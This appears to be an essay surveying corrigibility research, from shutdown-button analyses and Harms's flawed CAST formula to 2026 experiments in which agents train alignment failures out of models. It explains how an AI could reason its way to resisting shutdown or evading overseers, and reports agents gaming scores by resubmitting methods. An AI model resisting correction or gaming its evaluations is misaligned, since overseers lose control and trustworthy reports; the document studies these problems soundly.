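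Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, lists four things that Soares and colleagues asked of such an AI. It should have a reason to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, no reason to prevent anyone from pressing it, and no reason to press it itself. It should also build other AIs only if they obey shutdown commands too. Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. For example, an AI that earns a large reward for shutting down will obey the button, but it will also press it.

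The 2015 plan to put each version to sleep and correct the next one relied on the AI being too weak to resist. A corrigible AI would cooperate even if it could resist.

### A ravine instead of a balance beam

Christiano uses the word more broadly in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. In his sense, a corrigible AI helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. It also helps them make sure that later AIs do the same.

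Christiano imagines an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about the AI itself. When the overseer presses the off button, the AI turns off because the overseer wants it to at that moment. He thinks a fairly crude model of people is enough to predict that someone who presses an off button wants the machine off, or that people don't want an AI to lie to them. Yudkowsky objected that such predictions seem easy only from a human point of view. Christiano answered that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is objectively easier than inventing a clever deception.

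An ordinary AI tries to pass its goal on to its successors unchanged, so any fault in the goal lasts. A corrigible AI may also have a faulty picture of what its overseer wants, but it knows that the overseer would prefer a more accurate one, so it has a reason to build successors that understand the overseer better. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a wide range of starting points lead to much the same place. He compares a series of such AIs to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because the walker can stumble without leaving the path.

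A simple model makes the claim more definite:

error(n+1) = r × error(n) + s

Here error(n) is how far version n falls short of what people want, r is the fraction of that error that carries over to the next version, and s is the new error each redesign adds. In the table, the initial error is 0.10 and s is 0.01.

| r | Start | After 1 redesign | After 2 | After 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
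| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | Settles at 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Stays at 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.385 | Keeps growing |

If r is below 1, the error settles at s/(1 − r), however large it was at the start. With r at 0.5, designers could start with a much worse AI and still end with an error of 0.02. With r at 0.9, each redesign adds as much error as it removes. If r is above 1, each redesign increases the error.

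The model is only illustrative, because real faults don't lie on a single scale and nobody has measured r. But the dispute over Christiano's claim is largely about the value of r. That value may also depend on the size of the error, so that small errors shrink and large ones grow. The basin would then have an edge, and designers don't know where it is.

Christiano conceded that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin, and that corrigibility learned in training may not hold in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky worried that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then reconsider the principle once it is more intelligent and do something extreme. He wanted a principle simple enough for people to formalise and check. Christiano doubted that the AI would hold corrigibility as an explicit principle, because he expected corrigibility to shape how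 the AI reasons. He gave perhaps a 50% chance that people can state a clean and useful concept of corrigibility in advance.

### The off-switch game

An AI might also accept correction because it is unsure what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analysed a robot that tries to do what is good for a human but doesn't know how good a particular action would be. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

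Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. A well-informed human will veto the action only if it is bad, so the robot's options are worth

acting at once: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2

switching itself off: 0

waiting: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

This robot wouldn't have acted without permission anyway, but a more optimistic one should also wait. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.8, acting is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 0.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never the worse choice if the human is rational, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could turn out either way. The human's decision gives the robot free information, which can't make a rational decision worse on average. A switch that went off at random would give the robot no such reason to wait.

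If the human chooses wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is still better for a robot that is 80% confident, with an expected value of 0.68 against 0.4 for acting. But for a robot that is 95% confident, acting is worth 0.85 and waiting only 0.845, so it acts without asking. This can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an AI that becomes much more capable than people may come to see all of them as too unreliable to defer to.

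*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version of the game where the human first communicates a preference and the robot learns from it. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human prefers. But designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less sure than the evidence warrants will be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

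### A plus sign in place of a minus sign

The robot in the game is uncertain about the right things and to the right degree. Carey asked what happens if programmers get that uncertainty wrong. He used a version of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI tries to help a person while learning what that person values.

In his example, the value of a risky action depends on a number θ, which only the human knows and which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the programmers have entered 2 + 52θ by mistake, and the AI calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human says about θ can change its choice.

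In half of these cases, θ is 1 and the human loses 50. That happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. In the other 95% of cases the human gains at most 2, which adds at most 1.9 to the average and doesn't make up for the loss.

Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. The AI assumes that the human nearly always recommends the best action, but its formula never ranks shutting down as the best action. It can therefore explain an order to shut down only as one of the human's rare mistakes.

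Carey says that wrong starting probabilities would cause the same trouble with only trivial changes to the example. The off-switch game shows how. Suppose the action really has a 40% chance of being harmful, but the robot starts out believing the chance is one in a million. It also believes, correctly, that the human chooses wrongly 1% of the time. If the human presses the switch, the robot's new probability that the action is harmful is

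(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001.

The robot is still 99.99% sure that the action is good and that the human has made a mistake. It could have predicted this, so it has no reason to ask. People want an off switch that works when the rest of the design has failed, but this one fails along with the rest.

Carey tries several fixes. If the AI has a built-in rule to obey shutdown orders, the human can tell it to take the safe action and then shut down. This yields 1 if the AI works properly and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty AI can find a route that avoids the button, it will take it and the losses return. Programmers could give the AI a large reward for shutting down, but then it would shut down even when it worked properly, and nobody would gain anything.

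They could also give the AI exactly as much reward for shutting down as it expected from carrying on, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's called utility indifference. In Carey's simple version, the AI will still avoid the button if doing so brings any small benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

Another suggestion is that the AI follow orders during a trial period and act on its own afterwards only if it has predicted the orders well. Carey imagines an AI that can't tell a good action from a bad one. During the trial, the human always orders the good one, and the AI predicts this perfectly because it treats the two as the same action. After the trial, it does the bad one forever.

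He would prefer a small shutdown module that people could verify separately, in an AI that would have no reason to remove it even if everything else about the AI were wrong. He thought describing such a system was quite feasible but left that to others. Verifying a small module should be much easier than verifying a whole theory of human values. The hard part is giving the AI no reason to bypass the module, since every repair he tried either failed to do this or left the AI useless.

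### When the AI has nothing left to learn

Even an AI with reasonable starting probabilities may not stay uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out Yudkowsky's objection to relying on an AI's uncertainty about what people want. An AI updates when it revises its probabilities based on evidence. Once it has learned everything it can about what people want, it has no further reason to defer to them.

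Suppose an AI thinks that people have one of two goals, each equally likely, and that the best possible score is 1. If it pursues a compromise between the two goals, it expects to score 0.4. If it shuts down, it expects people to pursue their real goal themselves, less skilfully than it could, and score 0.6. Between these two options, it prefers to shut down. But if it avoids shutdown, studies people until it knows which goal is theirs and then pursues it, it expects to score 0.9. An intelligent AI can foresee this from the beginning, so it may resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

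The AI defers to people only because it thinks their actions depend on the right goal, which means it can learn the goal by watching them. If designers made it believe that it couldn't, it would have no reason to defer. Uncertainty that no evidence can remove doesn't help either, because the AI will average over the remaining possibilities and behave as if it had a single fixed goal.

The AI may well remain somewhat uncertain about what people want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there can be a limit to how sure an AI becomes when it infers goals from people's actions. For example, an action may be the single best one for someone's real goal but one of two equally good best actions for a different goal. If the AI starts out considering the two goals equally likely and sees a perfectly rational person take that action, its confidence in the real goal rises only to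 two-thirds.

Defenders of uncertainty can reply that an AI may be right to resist shutdown. If it has learned what people want and can provide it better than they can, people are better off when it resists, just as toddlers are better off when their parents don't obey them during tantrums. Arbital largely accepts this. If designers could write starting probabilities that reliably led a superintelligence to people's true values, they could let it improve itself at any speed and would hardly need corrigibility.

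The danger comes from starting probabilities that leave out people's true values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute between Yudkowsky's institute and Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. It might welcome correction about the colour, but nothing people told it would make it doubt its goal of making paperclips.

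This suggests that fully updated deference is mostly Carey's problem on a longer timescale. A commenter in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* didn't find it very compelling as a separate objection, though he had other reasons for rejecting reliance on uncertainty for a superintelligence. He agreed that uncertainty matters only while the AI still has something to learn, but that could be quite a long time, and uncertainty might be useful until then.

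Arbital also suggests that starting probabilities that lead an AI to human values could plausibly be much simpler to write than a description of those values, which supports the general case for indirect specification. But according to the entry, every formal proposal for such probabilities had failed almost at once as of 2017. Designers who did have them could first try them in a system that only reports its conclusions, and examine what it had learned before letting any system act on it.

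Christiano avoids relying on the AI's theory of people's values. In his view, an AI that defers only because it shares its overseer's long-term values becomes an adversary if their values differ even slightly. An AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences can still turn off when asked, even if it is wrong about what people would conclude after long reflection.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

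Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks designers should give an AI no goal except corrigibility. He calls this proposal Corrigibility as Singular Target, or CAST. Earlier proposals mostly added corrigibility to some other goal, such as curing cancer. An AI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to stay switched on, which conflicts with corrigibility. Harms's AI would work on cancer only because people had asked it to. According to the introduction to his interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, essentially nobody has tested CAST, though developers could reward models for behaviour such as a willingness to shut down or surrender power.

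Harms also tried to write the goal as a formula. The AI would maximise people's "power", roughly how much their actions make the world go the way they want. In *Serious Flaws in CAST* (2025), he reports that the formula would give an AI a reason to ruin the universe.

With some simplifying assumptions, the formula is

power = the average of v(f(w, v)) − v(f(w, w)).

The function f describes the AI's policy. It gives the world f(w, v) that the AI would bring about if a person's real values were w but they acted like someone with values v. In f(w, w), they act on their real values. The formula scores both worlds by v, subtracts one score from the other, and averages the result over many possible choices of v and w. Harms included the subtraction to provide a baseline, so that someone whose actions made no difference would have zero power.

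He expected the AI to score highest by always giving people what their actions indicated they wanted. But it can score higher by obeying people only when their actions don't match their values, and ruining the world when their actions do match.

For example, suppose people want either tea or coffee, and the formula treats every combination of v and w as equally likely. The right drink is worth 10, the wrong one 0, and a ruined world −100 to everyone.

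| The AI's policy | Score if v and w differ | Score if v and w are the same | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve what the person orders | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 5 |
| Serve the order if it doesn't match what the person wants, otherwise ruin the world | 10 − (−100) = 110 | −100 − (−100) = 0 | 55 |

When v and w are the same, the two scores cancel, so the AI loses nothing by ruining the world. When they differ, the ruined world is the baseline, and a worse baseline makes the AI's obedience score higher. Real people who want tea usually order tea, so this AI would usually ruin the world. Harms warns that it might take over the Earth and torture people.

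The obvious repair is to drop the subtraction, which would give the obedient policy in the example a score of 10 and the ruinous one −45. But Harms worries that, given an ambiguous instruction, the repaired AI would favour actions that suit most possible values. Since power is useful for most of them, it might gather power until somebody clarified the instruction. Another repair keeps the subtraction but makes the formula even more complicated. Harms now considers the formula useful only as a warning.

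Nobody was about to run an AI on the formula, and Harms had warned readers not to trust his mathematics. But the researchers who read it don't seem to have noticed the problem, although few of them checked it closely. Harms found it by chance while working on a toy example. This specification error is striking because the formula is short and Harms was trying to describe something he considers much simpler than human values.

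Corrigibility may still be a good target despite the error, since designers could train an AI on examples of corrigible behaviour instead of using a formula. They would still have to decide which examples count as manipulation, because an AI could obey every order while influencing which orders people give. Harms's early measure of manipulation compared people's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He recognised that this would count even a useful conversation about philosophy against the AI.

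Harms still believes that corrigibility should be the AI's only goal, and calls this the least doomed way to build a very capable AI, although he thinks people would be wiser to wait. Human values are more complicated and more philosophically contentious than corrigibility, so designers would have to convey more information perfectly. Designers might also be able to recover from a near miss at corrigibility. For instance, part of an imperfect AI might notice that another part was planning to evade its overseers, leave a note for the developers and shut the AI down. He expects that if designers gave the AI other goals as well, pursuing them could gradually override its corrigibility.

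### Testing a ship on a lake

Harms has also become less confident about the basin of attraction. Two AIs can have very different designs even if they are similarly corrigible in how they behave. If neural networks could come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it, developers would have to build an almost entirely different kind of mind to fix the remaining faults. Such a large change could easily take the AI out of the basin.

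Jeremy Gillen, who persuaded him of this, sets out a related argument in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He imagines people who build a new kind of cargo ship and can test it only on a lake. They soon find and fix the leaks. But the customer needs a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests alone won't show what salt, rust and large waves do to the ship, so the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

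In Gillen's comparison, the storm stands for the period after an AI has helped with ten large research projects. By then the AI has redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its habits and aims, and it may have found that it no longer endorses some habit that made it look corrigible. He thinks machine learning makes this problem worse, because developers can train an AI on examples of a fault until the fault disappears from their tests, without knowing whether they have removed its cause.

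The error model can represent this if it separates faults that tests reveal from faults they don't. Suppose 0.08 of the original error is visible and 0.02 is hidden. Each redesign halves the visible part and adds 0.01 to the hidden part.

| Redesigns | Visible error | Hidden error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
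| 4 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.065 |

The developers see the error halve every time, but the total stops falling after two redesigns and then begins to rise.

Gillen considers this approach almost certain to fail. That seems too confident, since his estimate comes from imagining how AIs might go wrong, and he admits this method could overstate the risk. One reader asked why an AI couldn't report a problem when it first began to notice it. Another pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, and have doubts long before they leave. Gillen agreed that an AI can have such a period of doubt, but he expects that it will often change its mind quickly once it turns its attention to the question. He also agrees that catching more faults improves the odds somewhat.

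A commenter on Harms's post suggested that r could rise above 1 if an AI that flatters its overseers earns slightly more reward than one that is frank with them, because each round of training would then push it further from corrigibility. The commenter still wanted corrigible AIs for limited purposes, but would rather have them work on biotechnology to make people more intelligent than on alignment. To do alignment research, an AI has to think about how an AI's goals might break down when it reflects on them, which is quite close to reflecting on its own goals. If the commenter is right, working on friendliness is one of the tasks most likely to make a corrigible AI stop being corrigible.

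## Language models set to do alignment research

Developers have started giving alignment research to AIs anyway. They describe the task in English instead of writing a utility function for it. The language model, which earlier training has made fairly obedient, then reads papers, writes code and runs experiments.

### The automated alignment researcher

OpenAI announced the best-known plan to have AI do alignment research in July 2023. According to its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had four years to find out how to control AIs much smarter than people, using 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The Decoder's *Superalignment* quotes the team's goal as "the first automated alignment researcher", with human-level ability. This researcher would align a more capable system, which would align a still more capable one,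 and so on.

OpenAI's plan resembles the one in the 2015 forum post, but the poster limited every version to the level of a human genius so that people could stop it. In OpenAI's plan, each system is more capable than the last, so a fault that isn't fixed at one stage carries over to a system that is harder to stop.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and kept working on the idea. He co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with Wen, Qiu and others. It describes AI agents (models that act over many steps, for example by running programs) working on how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that the agents did better than human researchers. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) described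 an agent that repairs specified faults in language models, such as political bias, with little human help.

Anthropic now openly discusses using its models to align their successors, though mostly as a possibility. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it notes that models already contribute to the development of their successors and asks, "Could our language models be used to help align themselves?" In a later announcement, it says that once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, "we might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors". Some of its researchers write in a post that models able to automate much of AI research are plausibly a couple of years away, and ask what would follow if Anthropic relied substantially on them for alignment.

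Developers delegate more modest tasks today. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a piece of journalism, describes models that interpret the inner workings of other models, look for misuse and audit new systems. It places all these tasks on the lowest of four levels of automation, where people write the procedure and AIs carry out parts of it.

### What GPT-4 changed

Developers can give such instructions because language models usually interpret a request as intended and act on it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this makes part of the problem much easier than Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had expected. He was writing about GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

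Barnett reads them as thinking that designers had two hard jobs. One was to write a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and the other was to make an AI care about that function. He cites a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and said the first difficulty was everything that Mickey's objective left out. Since the fault was in how Mickey specified the goal, Barnett takes this as evidence that Soares expected writing the function to be hard too.

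Barnett thinks GPT-4 comes close to doing the first job. It generally gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, and people can read those answers, which matters to him because an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. Developers could soon describe an outcome to such a model, ask whether it is good, and use the model's answers as their function. He concludes that "the value identification problem is easier than how MIRI people originally portrayed it". He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

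Soares remembered the old argument differently. He recalled people assuming that an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". Yudkowsky's 2024 note on the story of the burning building makes a similar point. Soares has also said that most of the problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", which is close to the forum critic's guess that 98% of the work is the same for any goal. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language this well so early, and called it "an update to some of our models of AI".

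The two sides would accept different evidence. Barnett offered to bet that AIs would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. In the comments he asked for an example of something people can do that models still won't be able to do by, say, 2028. That is a fair test of his claim, but a reply apparently from Soares said it didn't address their disagreement, because ordinary people can't pick out concepts that are safe to optimise very hard either. If the difficulty is making an AI care, the relevant evidence is what an AI pursues when it has the power to get it, and a conversation about ethics provides little of that evidence. This view is therefore harder to test than Barnett's, at least while people could still act on the result.

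Part of the dispute is about the phrase "human values", which can mean what people say when asked or what they would conclude after long reflection. GPT-4 is good evidence about the first but much weaker evidence about the second, because small flaws in a model's picture of how people reflect could add up to a large difference in the conclusions it expects them to reach. Barnett regards coherent extrapolated volition as something to hope for, well above the minimum needed to avoid extinction. He points out that Yudkowsky has said he would settle for an AI that very probably doesn't kill everyone.

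A year later, Barnett restated his view in terms of behaviour. He wrote that around 2015, people on LessWrong commonly expected designers to give an AI a goal and the AI to follow it to a literal extreme. Language models, he argued, mostly do what the user meant. This seems right for current models, and it counts against stories in which the wording of a request causes the disaster. A modern model asked to plan the rescue from the burning building would produce a plan that kept the mother alive.

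It is less clear that the model's judgement would stay reliable if an AI searched for plans the model approves. Suppose the model wrongly approves one terrible plan in a thousand, which is rare enough that users hardly notice. An AI that generates a million terrible plans will find about a thousand that pass. Human judges have the same weakness, so a model that matches an average person's judgement may be good enough to give advice but not to decide what a superintelligence does.

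Another problem is that Barnett's function judges outcomes rather than designs. To test a proposed friendly AI with it, someone would first have to know what outcome that AI would produce after years of improving itself, and good moral sense isn't enough to predict that.

### Ten failures with a score

Researchers can avoid making that prediction by choosing faults that show up immediately. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten such faults out of small language models.

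| Failure | What counts as failing |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Doing harm, or secretly acquiring things, for a needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what it knows to be false |
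| Hallucination | Making claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know |

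For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one graphics processor and received a score. The agents shared their results on a forum, so they could build on one another's work.

The score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking them. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect result the training had covered:

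share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

On one hallucination benchmark the untrained model scored 0.577, so it would have to reach about 0.79 to close half the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one. A method that closes 60% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 60%, while one that closes 90% on two and nothing on the third scores zero, although the ordinary average is 60% in both cases.

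Several rules limited how agents could earn the score. They never saw the test items and weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model into the weaker one. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. They also kept secret one extra benchmark for each failure, and ran Petri, a tool in which one AI invents awkward conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another.

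According to Anthropic's summary, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results didn't generalise, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered a good deal.

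The check for lost ability could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out little besides a collapse. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

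This is less impressive than it sounds, as Chen and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The agents saw the score of every method they tried, about 150 for each failure, while the people submitted an idea and never saw its score. Chen and colleagues reported the agents' best result, and the best of 150 noisy scores will be partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on abilities and scored above zero, so the agents only had to beat zero or an idea that had failed the check.

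According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, according to the same summary.

More surprisingly, human ideas didn't help the agents. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. On these tasks, the agents don't seem to need a person to tell them where to begin. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so this would matter even if the agents were considerably worse.

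The agents needed people to define success. People chose the ten failures, read about 25 test items and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark before admitting it, and wrote the rules about lost abilities and copied behaviour. Human judgement therefore still decides what counts as a fix, but at an earlier stage. The blog version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, but fallible humans wrote the benchmarks, and another language model marks the answers to some of them. The paper omits that phrase, and its title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

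The agents tried to raise their scores, as instructed. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, which would not make a model any safer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, research questions that no benchmark could score. They took the questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personalities that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained to handle. Each agent had six days,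 $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The first paper scored 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the second scored 1, a strong rejection. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the original researchers had started with.

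They went wrong afterwards by testing their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropping them when the results looked weak, and moving on to something less ambitious. The agent with the second question rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left, but it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The reviewer called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap". An AI asked to solve friendliness might similarly produce a long, proof-like document arguing that the problem can't be solved.

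AI reviewers read the agents' drafts over many rounds, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Many of its complaints matched those of the human reviewers, but it listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues wonder whether AI reviewers could be used to train better researchers. They can't yet tell, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

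Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues mention that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which may have influenced how they designed the test. A second run on the question about tables used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and it went wrong in much the same ways. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model on this kind of research, and newer models may well do better.

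Both studies used Opus 4.8, so a difference in models can't explain why it succeeded in one and failed in the other. The obvious explanation is that the first study supplied a score. Another is the speed of feedback, since an agent in the first study could learn from a new experiment every hour or so, while an agent in the second had one paper to write and no reliable sign of progress. Both probably mattered, and they are connected because fast feedback requires something to measure.

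### How far a set of benchmarks reaches

Perhaps developers could keep adding benchmarks until the benchmarks cover all of friendliness. The number ten is arbitrary, and agents that can handle ten benchmarks could presumably handle a hundred. Chen and colleagues have already used agents to reduce all ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each benchmark rules out some unfriendly systems, much as a reader can reject a definition of friendliness after finding one monstrous consequence.

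The benchmarks in the study average about 200 test items, too few to reliably catch rare failures. If a model does something terrible in one conversation in 100,000, a set of 200 typical conversations has about a 0.2% chance of including a case. With a million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day. Developers can search for rare failures, but only if they have some idea what to look for.

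Other failures don't exist yet. A small model can't take over a company's servers, so no benchmark can show whether it would if it could. Chen and colleagues list this as a problem for their approach, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve. They suggest training an AI to predict what will go wrong in the next generation of models from what went wrong in earlier ones. This is a good idea partly because developers can test the predictions by checking whether those failures appear in the next generation. The test no longer works once the next generation is so capable that its first serious failure can't be undone.

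Some of the research can't have a benchmark, such as deciding whether the tests, taken together, are good reason to believe that a system is safe to run. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on this step in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They call such tasks "fuzzy" and argue that people find many of them hard to supervise. They set aside the possibility that an AI sabotages the research. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a solution, because people would at least know they had failed. They worry that honest AIs will produce a convincing safety assessment that contains a serious mistake, and that neither people nor other AIs will notice it.

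People already make such mistakes, so it isn't obvious that AIs would make things worse. They might, because copies of a model tend to miss the same things. If ten independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.0006%. If the reviewers are ten copies of one model that tend to miss the same flaws, that chance could be close to 30%. Human reviewers aren't independent either, because they have read the same papers, but they differ more than copies do. A laboratory that replaced a hundred researchers with ten thousand copies of one model could do far more checking but be less likely to catch certain errors.

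### A weaker model trains a stronger one

One experiment comes closer to what OpenAI planned in 2023. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 reduce all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

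The best set had about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. The comparison favors Sonnet 5, because the usual procedure presumably has to address more than ten failures, while Sonnet 5 worked on exactly the ones that the test measured. Petri provided both the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise and the 65% figure. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't directly apply to alignment overall, and they didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

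The difference in ability was small, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on an index of general capability and the early Opus 4.8 scoring 158. The plan calls for small steps, and the experiment is decent evidence that one such step can work when people provide the test. In a chain of steps, somebody has to renew the tests each time, because each new model may fail in ways that its predecessor couldn't. Eventually the models may be too capable for people to renew the tests.

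### The case for delegating and the case against

Carlsmith is cautiously in favour of automating alignment research, writing in the subtitle of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that "we have a real shot; there are a lot of ways we can fail". He wants a great deal of AI labour to go into making AI safe, and considers automated alignment research an especially important use of it. The AI he has in mind would match the best human alignment researchers, and people would have to be able to trust its work. Such an AI should be easier to build than a superintelligence that is safe to leave in charge, and it could then help with the superintelligence.

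Carlsmith thinks a lot depends on whether people can evaluate the models' work. They can check the output or the process that produced it, as when they trust a calculator because they know how it works. He is most hopeful about empirical research, where experiments can show that an idea is wrong. Conceptual research is harder to judge, so he would use empirical work to try to improve how people evaluate it, for example by testing whether a method of supervision catches errors that experimenters have planted.

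Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on such a plan in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that fairly weak AIs might help researchers see what is going on inside other AIs, but say that a researcher who can see a bad goal forming still has to know how to prevent it. They think an AI able to solve the whole problem would be so capable that people would need to align it first. They also doubt that people could recognise a correct solution, because the field is still at the stage of alchemy and its experts disagree about which proposals could work.

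Their first objection resembles the 2015 replier's argument, but it concerns danger rather than difficulty. Carlsmith answers that he is aiming for AIs about as capable as human researchers, who can make progress on alignment without being able to take over the world. Such AIs should be able to do the same, and developers can run many copies. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that human researchers have made too little progress for this to be reassuring. If the problem needs insight well beyond that of the best people, a thousand AIs at their level might only produce more of the same kind of research.

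The 2026 studies partly support each side. Opus 4.8 found useful training methods and is far from superintelligent, so an AI doesn't have to be dangerously capable to do some alignment research. But the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues couldn't recognize that an approach had failed and think of a better one, an ability Carlsmith's plan requires. The next few generations of models may have that ability, but nobody has shown that it would arrive before the abilities that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

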